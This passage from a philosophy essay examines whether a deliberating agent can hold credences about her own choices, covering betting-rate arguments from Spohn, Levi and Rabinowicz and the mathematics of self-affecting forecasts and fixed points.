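Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Heart of DARCness* that gaps like these are harmless and common. (DARC is Hájek's abbreviation for the strong form.) While a satellite navigation system is recalculating, for example, the old route no longer guides the driver and the new one hasn't appeared. Their main example is a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learned something important, and she spends the afternoon working out what it means. A constable who reported that afternoon that Marple was 75% confident would be misleading people, but he has no other number to report.

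Marple's credence about the butler's guilt, like a deliberating agent's credence about her own act, goes out of use and comes back. If Marple thinks a guilty butler would probably strike again, she also suspends her credence that there will be another murder. If she knew at breakfast that she would spend the afternoon thinking, the Reflection Principle, read literally, would require her to suspend her credence at breakfast. Liu and Price conclude that nobody should read the principle so literally. They say deliberation is the same kind of process as Marple's thinking, an update about what one will do.

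The comparison answers the complaint that credence gaps are bizarre, but it doesn't show that deciding has to produce one, as Liu and Price make clear. They imagine a machine that chooses between left and right by tossing an internal coin, and can estimate the result while the coin is in the air. Another machine has to unplug its own processor and toss that, so it can't estimate anything until the processor is plugged back in. Which machine human beings resemble is an empirical question. Maya doesn't seem much like the second, since she can lie there undecided while recalling that she usually gives in to the cold.

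Liu and Price's deeper argument concerns how people know their own minds. Maya searches her memory if someone asks what she believed yesterday about the weather, but she looks out of the window if they ask whether she believes it is raining now. She answers the question about her present belief by checking for rain, and philosophers call this feature of first-person thought transparency. Richard Moran, who took the term from Roy Edgley, held that it applies to action as well. When Maya asks herself "Will I run?", she normally answers by considering whether to run, thinking about the frost and her promise to her sister. Once she has decided, her knowledge of what she will do comes from the decision, not from her diary.

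Liu and Price illustrate the point with a guesthouse. Every morning the owner asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He always says yes to the second question but never orders any. Eventually she sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. For the guest, the second question only repeats the first. On this view, a person who is deciding what to do cannot answer such a question by consulting evidence about herself. The strong form is then true of credences based on that evidence, but she can still have credences that come from the decision itself, even a tentative one.

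Transparency explains why the message from Maya's sister sounds like a request for a decision, but Maya may also be able to take it as a request for a prediction. If her sister explains that she is only working out how many breakfasts to cook, Maya can write back "less than even" without having decided anything. Liu and Price allow that a phone in her pocket could keep predicting her choice while she deliberates, but they say the phone isn't part of the agent, because it takes no responsibility for what she decides. That is a reasonable way to use the word "agent", but Maya can also predict her choice from what she remembers of her diary, and that prediction would be the agent's own.

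### Beliefs that make themselves true

James Joyce, the decision theorist, thinks deliberation requires act credences. His account draws on Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and on a 1989 paper by David Velleman. Anscombe compared a shopping list with a detective's record of what the shopper buys. If butter is on the list but the shopper has picked up margarine, the shopper should change what is in the basket. A detective who wrote down butter should correct the record instead. An intention works like the list, because the world is supposed to fit it, and an ordinary belief works like the record.

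Velleman thought some beliefs can serve the same function as the list. Suppose Maya's believing she will run would make her run, and believing she won't would make her stay in bed. Whichever belief she adopts, she will have good evidence for it, because adopting it makes it true. Velleman called this epistemic freedom. She has no such freedom about rain, because believing it will rain doesn't make it rain.

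Joyce used this to answer the worry that someone who changes her mind seems to change a belief without learning anything. Maya, for example, might be certain that she has decided to stay in bed, and a minute later be certain that she has decided to run. Joyce's answer is that a belief about one's own decision supplies its own evidence. As Maya deliberates, her confidence that she will decide to run rises and falls with how good running looks compared with staying in bed. If she sees herself as in control, she also believes that deciding to run would make her run and that deciding against it would keep her at home. Her credences about what she will decide then fix her credences about what she will do.

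He agreed with Spohn that these credences don't justify a choice, and thought that "I am likely to run, so I should" is always a fallacy. In his view, they are part of the causal process that produces the act, and without them an agent can't make sense of the act as under her control. In 2007 he added that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore her evidence about what she is likely to do.

Liu and Price argue that this leaves Joyce very close to the people he was criticising. Ramsey distinguished making something true from discovering that it is true, and put intentions in the first category. Joyce accepts the distinction, but counts part of an intention as a special kind of belief. Ramsey would use "partly formed intention" for what Joyce calls a credence during deliberation. On either account, Maya reaches her view of what she will do by deciding, and doesn't have to derive it from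 her record.

Liu and Price are right about that, but they don't fully agree with Joyce, because they find a gap in his reasoning. Imagine a coin with "The result is heads" written on one side and "The result is tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true because it landed face up, yet a person could still have had good evidence about the toss beforehand. Similarly, Maya's final belief will make itself true, but that doesn't entitle her to ignore her diary before she forms it. Liu and Price fill the gap with transparency, and they think Joyce's claim is too weak. He says that Maya needn't follow the evidence about herself, whereas they say that she can't follow it while she is deliberating.

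The difference matters when someone has to justify a probability. Suppose that at 6:40 running and staying in bed look equally good to Maya, so on Joyce's model her confidence in each is 0.5. Suppose also that she ran on one in five of the past mornings when she was still undecided at that time. The 0.5 reflects how the options look to her and would be a poor forecast. If she may use her diary, she should tell her sister 0.2. If Liu and Price are right, she can't form that estimate until she stops deliberating. The assumption that her decisions take effect is also doubtful if her diary shows that she has sometimes decided to run and then fallen asleep again. In that case, her credence in running should stay below 1 even after she decides.

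### Control as probability that tracks desirability

Herrmann takes the middle position that an agent can have act credences and that these show what she controls. Roughly, Maya controls whether she runs if her probability of running goes up when she learns something that makes running more desirable. By contrast, when a farmer learns that his crops need water, rain becomes more desirable to him but no more probable.

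Herrmann's example comes from Keats's unfinished poem *Hyperion*. The titan Hyperion is deciding whether to fight Apollo, which is worth doing if Apollo comes alone but not if his sister Artemis joins him. Hyperion can ask the prophetess Phoebe, who may tell him the truth or may ignore the question. If he hears nothing, he will fight. On Herrmann's definition, he has complete control if two conditions hold for each option. First, he might learn something that would make the option best and raise his probability of taking it to 1. Second, nothing he might learn would make the option best without making him take it. With weaker control, learning that an option is best only raises his probability of taking it.

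This gives one solution to the puzzle of how Maya's forecast can be uncertain when she herself will settle whether she runs. Suppose she is sure she will run unless she learns that the path is icy, and her credence that she will learn this is 0.3. Her credence in running is then 0.7, and the remaining 0.3 reflects her uncertainty about what she will learn. Herrmann treats the runner who may give up her marathon as a case of weak control. If learning that the path is clear would raise Maya's credence in running only to 0.9, the remaining 0.1 is her credence that she will stay in bed even though she thinks running is better.

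The drawback is that, on Herrmann's view, a fully rational agent with complete control has nothing left to decide once she has learned everything relevant, because she is then certain what she will do. He concedes this point to Levi, who had argued that principles of choice would then have no options left to rule out. The agent still deliberates on this account, but she never has several options open to her once she has all her information. Herrmann thinks a person who sees herself as part of nature can accept that.

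He also objects to how Joyce and Hájek avoid this problem. Both hold that a person can be certain she won't do something and still be able to do it. Hájek says that a diner who is certain to choose the red wine can still choose the white. Herrmann replies that this gives her a power that, by her own beliefs, will never make any difference. Still, Hájek uses "able" as most people do, and Herrmann's own definition has odd results too. It implies that a diner doesn't control her choice between two equally good wines if nothing she could learn would make her prefer one. Herrmann also allows that the condition might hold by accident. Suppose Maya's sister always arranges what Maya would want, as soon as Maya knows enough to want it. The probabilities would then track what Maya finds desirable, but only because of what her sister does.

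### Certain and still undecided

Hieronymi, in *Prediction and Decision* (an April 2026 draft), denies Levi and Herrmann's assumption that certainty about an act leaves nothing to decide. She replaces the two standpoints with two questions, which differ in the reasons that bear on them. A tennis player who asks whether she will lose looks for evidence, such as her opponent's strength. If she asks whether to lose, she looks for reasons in favour of losing, such as saving energy. She can combine the two by deciding to throw the match because she expects to lose anyway.

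Hieronymi then separates being certain of an outcome from thinking that one's decisions can't affect it. A person with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a fatal illness, and nothing she does will change that chance. The outcome is uncertain, but it would be pointless for her to decide whether to fall ill. In what Hieronymi calls the happy cases, a person is certain of an outcome that she knows depends entirely on her decision. A woman may be certain that she will marry her partner because she is certain how she will decide. She still has to make the decision, and it would be foolish just to wait for the wedding to happen.

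Because an opponent will say that this woman has already decided and that her certainty comes from the decision, Hieronymi looks for certainty with another source. Suppose a person is considering whether to adopt a child, and her best friend, who knows her very well, is confident that she will. She trusts her friend, so she believes she will adopt. But she hasn't decided, because she doesn't yet see her reasons in the way her friend expects her to. As she gradually comes to see them that way, she doesn't need to forget what her friend said, and is more likely to think how well her friend knows her.

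In a stranger example, a woman pays neuroscientists to make sure that she decides to go for a walk every morning at half past seven. One cold morning she decides at seven to stay on the sofa, but remains confident that the scientists will somehow change her mind. At half past seven she thinks she might as well go, and goes. For half an hour, she had decided to stay in while confidently predicting that she would decide to walk.

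The friend's testimony counts heavily against the strong form of the crowding-out thesis. The woman's belief that she will adopt comes from evidence about herself, and she keeps it while she deliberates. Liu and Price could call it a stored record, like Marple's old 75%. But Marple's 75% had stopped guiding anything, while Hieronymi imagines that the woman may already be doing a little planning based on her belief. A state that rests on evidence and guides a person's plans seems to have everything it needs to count as a belief.

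The case less clearly refutes Levi's weak form, which concerns full belief, where there is no serious possibility of being wrong. Trust in even a very perceptive friend usually falls short of that. A critic could say that the woman has a credence of 0.98 and that the remaining 0.02 makes her deliberation genuine. The neuroscientists are meant to give her full belief, but in that story the decision is less obviously hers. Hieronymi's principle still seems right that being certain how you will decide doesn't amount to deciding.

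### Which disagreements are verbal

Some of these disputes are only about words. If Marple remembers her old 75% but no longer relies on it, people can disagree about whether it still counts as a credence while agreeing on everything else about her. Whether a person and her phone together make one agent is also a question about words, as is whether a half-formed intention is a kind of belief. "Deliberation" is ambiguous too, since it can mean Maya's whole morning of wavering or a single step in which she reconsiders. Liu and Price point out that Ramsey could accept act credences between the steps, because each step leaves Maya with a partial intention that she can take as evidence.

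Agreeing on terms would still leave other disputes, such as whether Maya can use evidence about herself to form an expectation, and plan by it, while her choice is still open. Liu and Price's account of transparency implies that she can't, but Hájek and Hieronymi hold that she can. The second view seems better supported, because people do appear to make such plans. A man still deciding whether to go to a party may arrange a lift home in case he goes, and take more trouble over it if he knows he nearly always ends up going.

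Another question is whether a person who is certain what she will do can still have a decision to make. Herrmann says no, because deciding is removing uncertainty about what one will do. Hieronymi says yes, because deciding is settling what to do for reasons, which a person may not yet have done even when she knows how things will turn out. The disagreement matters less for Maya, whose record leaves her far from certain. She can tell her sister that her probability of getting up is 0.375, or somewhat less if the bed is especially warm, and still have to decide whether to do it.

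## Measuring the belief with a bet

When Maya tells her sister that her probability of running is 0.375, her sister may wonder whether Maya really believes it to that degree. The standard test is to find Maya's betting rate.

The method works well for a ticket on rain. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, assumes that the ratio of fair price to prize is the same for all tickets on the same event, as long as the sums are modest. Suppose Maya would as readily buy as sell a ticket that pays £200 if it rains when the price is £90. That is her fair price, so her fair price for a £100 prize is £45. Dividing either price by its prize gives her credence in rain, 0.45.

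### Only the gain matters

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argued that this ratio is irrelevant when people bet on their own acts. Rabinowicz supplies numbers for the argument. Suppose running this morning is worth £4 less to Maya than staying in bed. Her sister offers her a ticket that costs £10 and pays £15 if she runs. If Maya buys it and runs, she gains £5 from the ticket, which leaves her £1 better off than if she had stayed in bed without it.

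Suppose the ticket costs £4 and pays £6. The gain is £2, so buying it and running would leave Maya £2 worse off than staying in bed without it. She should therefore buy the £10 ticket and refuse the £4 one, although each costs two-thirds of its prize. If the tickets were on rain, she would buy both when her credence in rain was above two-thirds and neither when it was below.

Maya should pay £90 for a ticket that pays £100 if she runs, because she would gain £10. She should refuse to pay £1 for one that pays £4, because she would gain only £3. If these were tickets on rain, no single credence could explain both choices, because buying the first would require a credence of at least 0.9 and refusing the second would require one of at most 0.25.

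Maya buys every ticket with a gain above £4 and refuses the others, so her sister can work out how much Maya dislikes the idea of running, but not how likely she thought she was to run. Liu and Price explain this by comparing Ramsey's method to a bank of switches. The agent uses each switch to accept or decline a gamble, and an observer infers her credences from all the settings. A gamble on how she will set one of the switches only gives her another reason to set it that way.

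Professional bookmakers rarely take bets from people who directly control the outcome. *Betting on weight loss … and losing* (Burger and Lynham, 2010) studies an exception, a market in which people bet on their own weight loss. They bet mainly to commit themselves to losing weight. About 80% lost their bets, despite payoffs as high as $7,350. Someone who bets to make herself diet may pay more than her credence in success would justify, so we can't infer her credence from the price.

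Rabinowicz objects that Spohn's argument works only if Maya is certain that she will run once she has the ticket. If she might buy the £10 ticket and then stay in bed, she risks £10 to end up £1 better off, so she should buy it only if her credence that she would then run is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Her possible loss therefore matters as well as her gain, contrary to what Spohn said.

Being in control of her legs doesn't give Maya this certainty. She may be sure that deciding to run would get her out of the house, and still not be sure that she would decide to run after buying the ticket. She could be certain if she knew that she always chooses the best option, but then she could also work out which option she would take. Under the weak form of the crowding-out thesis, a deliberating agent can't be certain of that, so Spohn would have to give up the weak form to prove the strong one.

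### When the offer changes the credence

Rabinowicz then gives Spohn a better argument, which doesn't require certainty. Suppose Maya's credence that she will run is 0.1 before anyone offers her a ticket. Her sister then offers her the ticket that costs £10 and pays £15 if she runs. Maya thinks she will probably buy it and very probably run if she does, so her credence in running rises to 0.8. Her betting rate should reflect which bets she would take, and it shouldn't depend on whether anyone has offered her one. Here the offer changes the credence it was meant to measure, which Herrmann calls a "disturbing measurement". If every credence has to match a betting rate, it seems that Maya has no credence about running.

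Rabinowicz objects that this argument proves too much. A ticket on a run next March would also give Maya a reason to run, so offering her one tonight would raise her credence that she will run in March. By the same reasoning, she would have no credence about what she will do in March, even though she isn't deliberating about it. Hájek makes a similar complaint about Spohn's original argument, in which deliberation plays no part.

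The probability rules lead to the same conclusion, as they did with the million in Newcomb's problem. Suppose Maya's sister offers her the March ticket tonight. Maya's credence that she will run in March is 0.9 if she buys the ticket, 0.3 if she doesn't, and 0.5 overall. Her credence that she will buy it must then be 1/3, since 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.5. But she is deciding about the ticket now, so to obey the strong form of the thesis she would have to give up her credence about March while the ticket was on offer.

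Spohn at first largely took this view. In 1977 he wrote that when he says he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, he means that he is unlikely to be in a situation where wearing them would be best, such as an unusually warm day or an offer of 1,000 marks. On this reading his credence is about the weather and other people's offers. This doesn't fit Maya's case very well, because part of her doubt is whether she will get up on a morning when running would be best. By 1999, as Rabinowicz notes, Spohn had come to accept credences about future acts, which Levi had accepted all along.

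People would find it hard to plan without such credences. In one of Rabinowicz's examples, the first of two players can end the game at once, with 9 for each, or pass. The second player can then end it with nothing for either, or pass back. If the first player gets another turn, she chooses between 10 each and nothing each. She has good reason to pass at the start only if she expects to choose 10 each at the end.

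### Bets that the agent forgets

Rabinowicz suggests a way to fix this for future acts. Maya's sister offers her a ticket that pays £10 if Maya does the March run, and tells Maya she will forget the ticket as soon as she buys it. The ticket remains valid, but Maya won't find out about it until after the day has passed, so it can't give her a reason to run. If her fair price for the ticket is £4, her credence that she will run is 0.4.

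Nobody can sell tickets like this, but ordinary betting rates also depend on imaginary conditions. A stranger who offers a bet on a horse may know something about it, so a sensible person who gets the offer becomes less confident that the horse will win. To avoid this, theorists imagine a bookmaker with no hidden motives or a machine that generates offers at random, and imagining a loss of memory isn't obviously worse.

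A defender of the strong form can argue that Maya's sister couldn't use a forgotten ticket this morning, while Maya is deciding whether to run, because if Maya decides about the ticket and the run at the same moment, she has no time to forget the ticket. Rabinowicz finds this limited argument convincing and accepts that an agent has no betting rate for an option at the moment of choosing it.

But deliberation usually lasts longer than a moment. Suppose Maya starts wavering at 6:40 and decides at 6:50. She could buy a ticket at 6:41, forget it, and go on wavering. Her fair price would then measure her credence in an act she was still deliberating about. Levi could reply that at 6:41 the choice is still in the future, and that he never objected to credences about future choices. That would be consistent, but it would allow Maya to have a credence during most of what people call deliberation.

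Rabinowicz also describes a bet that gives Maya no extra motive even if she remembers it. She agrees to a price for a £10 ticket, and her sister may then require her either to buy it or to sell it. Maya would profit from running if she bought the ticket and from staying in bed if she sold it, so while she has no idea which it will be, she has no new reason to run or to stay in bed.

With a credence of 0.375, she values the ticket at £3.75. At a price of £5, she would lose £1.25 on average as the buyer and gain £1.25 as the seller. Suppose she judges the deal by the worse of these two averages, a cautious rule that the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982. She will then reject every price except £3.75, where both averages are zero, so we can work out her credence from the price she accepts.

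For this to work, Maya must have no credence at all about whether she will be buying or selling. If she thought the two equally likely, the average gain and loss would cancel out at every price, and her sister would learn nothing from her answer. If she thought buying slightly more likely, she would again have a reason to run. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty is rare and that the method is not promising in practice. The method also depends on the cautious rule. Levi's rule for such cases instead breaks ties by looking at the worst possible outcome, and under that rule Maya would turn the deal down even at £3.75, because she might lose money.

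### Levi's betting rate of 1

Levi starts from the idea that a bet on an act adds to the agent's options. Suppose that on a mild morning, running is worth £5 to Maya and staying in bed is worth £1. Her sister offers to sell her a ticket that pays £2 if Maya runs. Maya can now run or stay in bed, with or without the ticket, and the value of each option that includes the ticket depends on the ticket's price.

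| | Ticket costs £1.80 | Ticket costs £2.00 | Ticket costs £2.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run with the ticket | £5.20 | £5.00 | £4.80 |
| Run without it | £5.00 | £5.00 | £5.00 |
| Stay in bed with the ticket | −£0.80 | −£1.00 | −£1.20 |
| Stay in bed without it | £1.00 | £1.00 | £1.00 |

At £1.80, her best option is to buy the ticket and run. At £2, running is equally good with or without the ticket, and at £2.20 she should run without it. So she should be willing to pay any price up to £2, the whole prize. She also shouldn't sell the ticket for less than £2, since she will run and have to pay out. Her fair price is £2 and her betting rate is 2/2, or 1. If her betting rate is her credence, she gives running a probability of 1 and staying in bed a probability of 0.

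(The prize has to be small for this to work. If the ticket paid £10, Maya would still pay up to £10 for it. But she would also be glad to sell it for £9 and stay in bed, which would leave her with £10 in value, against £5 for running. She would then have no single fair price.)

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, adds that the fair price is exactly the whole prize, so Maya should be absolutely certain that she will run. On his version of the weak thesis, each option must be a serious possibility for her. If she is certain that she will run, staying in bed is no longer one of her options.

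The same reasoning applies to any choice. If two options are equally good and a third is worse, the agent should pay the whole prize for a ticket on "one of the two good ones", and the third option is then no longer available to her. She may rationally choose any option that remains, so a rule such as "maximise expected utility" would never exclude anything. Levi thinks that a rule of choice must be able to forbid something people could have done, so he concludes that they should not have credences about their options.

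### The act with the bet, and the bet alone

Rabinowicz replies that Levi has shown only that Maya would buy the ticket and run, not that she would buy the ticket considered by itself. He compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. The motorist is happy to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he isn't sure that he will swerve. Similarly, if Maya has any doubt that she will run, she shouldn't pay £2 for a ticket that pays £2, because she can't gain anything and might lose her money. Rabinowicz thinks her betting rate depends on which tickets she would buy by themselves, not on which she would buy as part of a package with the run.

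Levi answers that there is no room for this doubt. If running with the ticket is one of Maya's options, she must be certain that she would do it if she chose it, because otherwise it would not be an option. He adds that she could consider the ticket on its own only if she could just accept or refuse it and had no choice about whether she ran. Levi agrees that in that position her betting rate would measure her credence. But she would not be deliberating about the run, so the example would not be an objection to his thesis.

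Levi thinks the betting rate depends on the agent's situation, and Rabinowicz is looking for one that doesn't. Levi seems right that Maya can be sure of carrying out a package if she chooses it. But before she has chosen, she can be unsure which package she will choose, and an act credence should describe this uncertainty. Her willingness to pay £2 is a fact about what she would do with the ticket. As Herrmann recounts, Joyce made a similar point about time. Once Maya has decided to run, she will be certain that she is going to, but that certainty doesn't show what she believed while she was still deliberating.

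Ties make the problem clearer. Suppose Maya likes running in the park and by the canal equally, and may buy a ticket on either route but not both. She would be willing to pay the whole prize for either ticket and then run that route. Rabinowicz points out that Levi's reasoning would then give each route a probability of 1, which is impossible. Levi agrees that this would be absurd, but says that when two options tie, the agent's preferences don't settle the price she should pay for a ticket on one of them, and only the ticket on "one or the other" has a betting rate of 1.

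That avoids the contradiction but weakens his case. Maya would pay the full price for the park ticket because she could then make it win. She has the same reason when she prefers the park, so if paying the full price doesn't show that she is certain in the first case, it is hard to see why it should in the second.

Levi and Hájek agree about more than their titles suggest. Levi writes that if Maya has a betting rate while she is deliberating, it doesn't reveal how strongly she believes that she will run. He also says that his argument always depended on treating credences as betting rates, and that an agent who has act credences is not incoherent. Hájek notes that Levi elsewhere rejected the link between credences and betting rates. In discussing a Dutch book argument about how people should revise their credences, Levi said that an agent who saw the sure loss coming would refuse some of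 the bets, even though her credences made each of them fair.

### Must a rational agent be certain that she is rational?

Levi's argument ends with the agent certain that she will choose rationally, but Hájek doubts that a rational agent must be certain of this. Whether Maya is rational is a matter of fact, and her evidence about it is mixed. Her diary may record mornings when she thought running was better but stayed in bed. Even if she is sure that she is thinking clearly now, she may not be sure that she will be when she has to choose.

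Any such doubt is enough to keep more than one option open. Suppose Maya has a credence of 0.95 that she will take the better option and run. Staying in bed is still a serious possibility, so a rule of choice can exclude it. Maya therefore has both an act credence and a rule that narrows her options, a combination Levi said was impossible. He can get from 0.95 to 1 only by appealing to the bet again.

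Hájek also argues that being certain of her own rationality would not let a person rule out the worse options. She can be sure that she will choose the best option and still need time to work out which one it is, and until then the others remain serious possibilities for her. Levi might say that an ideally rational agent sees the answer at once. But such an agent has no need to deliberate, so it would be her rationality that ruled out deliberation.

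Game theorists often assume that all the players know that everyone is rational, themselves included. Levi considers it an important result that his thesis conflicts with this assumption. Rabinowicz, building on work by the philosopher Frederic Schick, thinks theorists could usually assume less in single-round games. Each player could believe that the others are rational, and that they believe she is rational, without having an opinion about her own rationality.

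### What the failed measurement shows

The failure of the bet would show that Maya has no credence about running only if a credence were just a betting rate. The bet on sleeping well suggests that it is more than that. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but his confidence would drop sharply if a million dollars depended on it, because the bet would keep him awake. It doesn't follow that he had no confidence before the bet. The fault lies in using a bet to measure credence, and it also arises for events that aren't choices, such as falling asleep.

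Joyce reached the same verdict in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), where he blamed Levi's conclusion on a flawed model of how to measure belief. He thought act credences are hard to measure but not incoherent. The philosopher Howard Sobel made the related remark to Rabinowicz that people who are deliberating aren't usually wondering what they will do, but if someone interrupts to ask, they find they already have an opinion. It would be odd to think the question had created it.

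Someone can still define a credence by the gambles an agent would accept, as Ramsey did. Liu and Price argue that on this definition a person has no credence about an act while she is choosing it, but that other models of belief can include such a credence. They accept Rabinowicz's conclusion if it is only about credences defined this way. Ramsey's definition therefore makes the strong form of the thesis true.

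Levi's considered view is that act credences may exist but are a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that doesn't help deliberation. He thinks credences are for calculating expected values, and that act credences can't be used this way without making the rules of choice empty. This claim doesn't depend on whether anyone can measure act credences.

Rabinowicz replies that uselessness is a poor reason for getting rid of a credence, and he suggests a use for this one. If an option looks unattractive and Maya is unlikely to choose it anyway, she can spend less time thinking about it. Spohn told him that this confuses two subjects, because decision theory isn't a theory of how people deliberate. That seems a fair limit on decision theory, but it leaves Spohn and Levi with the narrower conclusion that Maya doesn't need the credence to rank running against staying in bed.

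Maya's sister may still want her forecast, but a bet is a bad way to get it. Paying Maya for accuracy, with what statisticians call a scoring rule, could also go wrong, because she could say she is certain to run and then run to collect the full payment. Her sister would do better to ask her without paying for the answer.

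## When believing you will act changes whether you act

If Maya's sister asks for a forecast without paying for it, no money depends on whether Maya runs. But the forecast can still change what she does. For example, it could make her complacent or encourage her to lay out her clothes the night before.

A response function describes this effect by giving the frequency f(p) with which Maya runs after holding credence p the night before that she will. For a forecast of rain the function is flat, because the meteorologist's credence doesn't affect whether it rains. Maya's function may slope up or down. It has to describe how her credence affects whether she runs, not just how the two are correlated. If she is confident mainly on evenings when she feels keen, the keenness may explain the runs, as it probably did when she left her shoes by the door.

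The response function f connects the two readings of her number by mapping a credence p to a frequency f(p). Her self-prediction is right when the two are equal, so a credence is a fixed point if f(p) = p. The shape of f determines how many fixed points she has and whether she could find one.

### Four response functions

Suppose f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. Maya then runs on 20% of mornings if she is certain she won't, and on 70% if she is certain she will. Solving p = 0.2 + 0.5p gives p = 0.4, the only fixed point. If she has believed 0.7 for years, her diary shows runs on 55% of mornings. The record is accurate, but if she adopts 0.55 as her credence, she will run on only 47.5%. Repeating this correction takes her from 0.7 to 0.55, 0.475 and 0.4375, halving her distance from 0.4 each time. If she knew f, she could solve the equation and adopt 0.4 immediately. Both methods lead toward 0.4, a frequency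 that may never appear in her old diary.

Now suppose Maya hates being predictable, so she runs if her credence that she will run is below one half and stays in bed otherwise. Since f takes only the values 0 and 1, these are the only possible fixed points. But a credence of 0 makes her run, and a credence of 1 keeps her in bed. So f has no fixed point, and any credence she holds is wrong by at least a half.

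The mathematician Scott Garrabrant described a program of this kind in a 2020 talk, *What would I do?* The program estimates the probability that it will output "left", then outputs "left" if the estimate is below one half and "right" otherwise. Its estimates come from a logical inductor, an idealised method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a program will output. Over many rounds, the estimate approaches one half and the outputs look like coin tosses. If the estimate kept rising clearly above one half, a gambler could bet on "right" in just those rounds and win every time, but nobody can profit from a logical inductor like that forever. In any single round, the program still does the opposite of what it estimates to be more likely. Garrabrant added that the share of "left" outputs need not settle down. It only has to keep returning close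 to one half, so very long runs of "left" are possible.

Confidence can also reinforce itself. Suppose Maya's chance of running when her credence is p is f(p) = 3p² − 2p³. Then f(p) − p = p(2p − 1)(1 − p), which is zero at 0, 1/2 and 1, so she has three fixed points. She never runs if she is certain she won't, and always runs if she is certain she will. At 1/2 she runs half the time, but a small change in her credence would lead her away from that point. With a credence of 0.6 she runs on about 65% of mornings, and if she keeps correcting her credence to match, it rises through 0.72, 0.80 and 0.90 towards 1. From 0.4 it falls through 0.35, 0.28 and 0.20 towards 0.

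Each correction multiplies a small error by roughly the slope of f at the fixed point. The error shrinks if the slope is between −1 and 1 and grows if it is below −1 or above 1. Here the slope is 1.5 at 1/2 and zero at both ends, so credences near 1/2 move away from it, and credences near 0 or 1 move closer to that end. With the same response function, Maya could never run one winter and always run another, and her forecast would be accurate in both.

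Finally, let f(p) = p. Maya then runs exactly as often as she believes she will, perhaps because a machine gets her out of bed with the probability she believes. Every credence is therefore correct. A diary with runs on 30% of mornings confirms her credence of 0.3, but only because she held that credence. If she had held 0.9, her diary would have confirmed 0.9 equally well. She can't use evidence to choose between credences, so she has all the freedom that Velleman attributed to beliefs that work like intentions.

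### When a fixed point has to exist

Maya must have at least one fixed point if f is continuous, meaning that the frequency never jumps as her credence moves smoothly from 0 to 1. Frequencies lie between 0 and 1, so f(p) is at least p when p = 0 and at most p when p = 1. Since f(p) can't jump past p, the two must be equal for some credence from 0 to 1, inclusive.

The complacent Maya runs half the time when her credence is 0.7, but nine days in ten when it is 0.5. If f is continuous, she has a fixed point in between, because the frequency is above the credence at 0.5 and below it at 0.7. If f is a straight line over that stretch, the fixed point is about 0.633. But she wouldn't reach it by repeatedly resetting her credence to the frequency it produces. Starting from 0.65, she would go to 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9, moving further from the fixed point each time.

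The assumption that f is continuous could easily be false for Maya. If she sets a second alarm whenever she puts her chances of running below one half, f probably jumps at that point. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted chances fall below a cut-off. A fixed point can still exist when f jumps. If Maya runs when her credence is at least one half and stays in bed otherwise, 0 and 1 are both fixed points. f has no fixed point only if the frequency drops from above the credence to below it in a single jump and doesn't equal it anywhere else.

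Contrary Maya would still have trouble predicting her runs if she switched gradually rather than at exactly one half. Suppose her frequency falls steadily from 1 to 0 as her credence rises from 0.49 to 0.51. Then f is continuous and 0.5 is a fixed point. But at a credence of 0.502 she runs on only 40% of mornings, and at 0.51 she never runs. The fixed point helps only if she can keep her credence accurate to about a thousandth, which nobody can do.

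Perdomo proves that forecasters don't need continuity if they choose forecasts at random. The contrary Maya could toss a coin each night to choose between 0.49 and 0.51. Her forecasts would average 0.5, and she would run half the time. But anyone who sorted her diary by the exact forecast would find that she ran on every 0.49 morning and no 0.51 morning. Perdomo's guarantee doesn't cover this test, because it applies to tests that treat very similar forecasts alike. Randomizing also suits a weather office or a polling firm better than Maya, because she would have to believe the number the coin picked, while they would only have to publish it.

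### Forecasts that other people read

The mathematics comes from a dispute about public forecasts. As Perdomo recounts, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast could make it false. In 1954 Herbert Simon answered this argument for elections, and the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani did so for social events in general.

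Simon asked whether a pollster could publish a correct prediction if voters react to it by joining the likely winner or rallying to the underdog. Suppose a candidate would win 55% of the vote if the published forecast were 50%, and would lose a fifth of a percentage point for each point the forecast rises above 50%. A forecast of 55% would be wrong, because the candidate would then get 54%, but a forecast of 54.2% would be correct.

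Grunberg and Modigliani's main example was the price of a commodity. Suppliers read the price forecast P and decide how much to produce, which affects the price p. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) reduces the model to the equation p = R(P), so a public forecast is correct if R(P) = P. Like Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the argument about f(p) and p to many quantities at once. Such a forecast exists if R is continuous and the quantities stay within limits. In their conclusion, which Rochberg (1967) reprinted in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, they describe these conditions as sufficient but not necessary. They claimed only that if a forecaster could predict correctly in private, a correct public prediction is possible too. They treated whether anyone can predict prices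 in private as a separate question, and thought the main difficulties lay there.

The philosopher Roger Buck took Grunberg and Modigliani to mean that a forecaster publishes a number, sees how people react, and keeps adjusting it until it matches what they do, if the adjustments converge. Their reply, *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), called this a tempting mistake. Their theorem is about whether a correct forecast exists, not whether repeated adjustments reach it. The difference matters for the complacent Maya, whose corrections get worse and worse even though 0.633 would be correct.

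We can prove that a correct forecast exists without knowing how to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, because the correct number changes with how far they believe it. Maya doesn't have to work out how far she will believe her own credence, because her credence is what she believes, though she can tell her sister a number she doesn't believe. She still has to know how she reacts to her own confidence, and few people have measured that.

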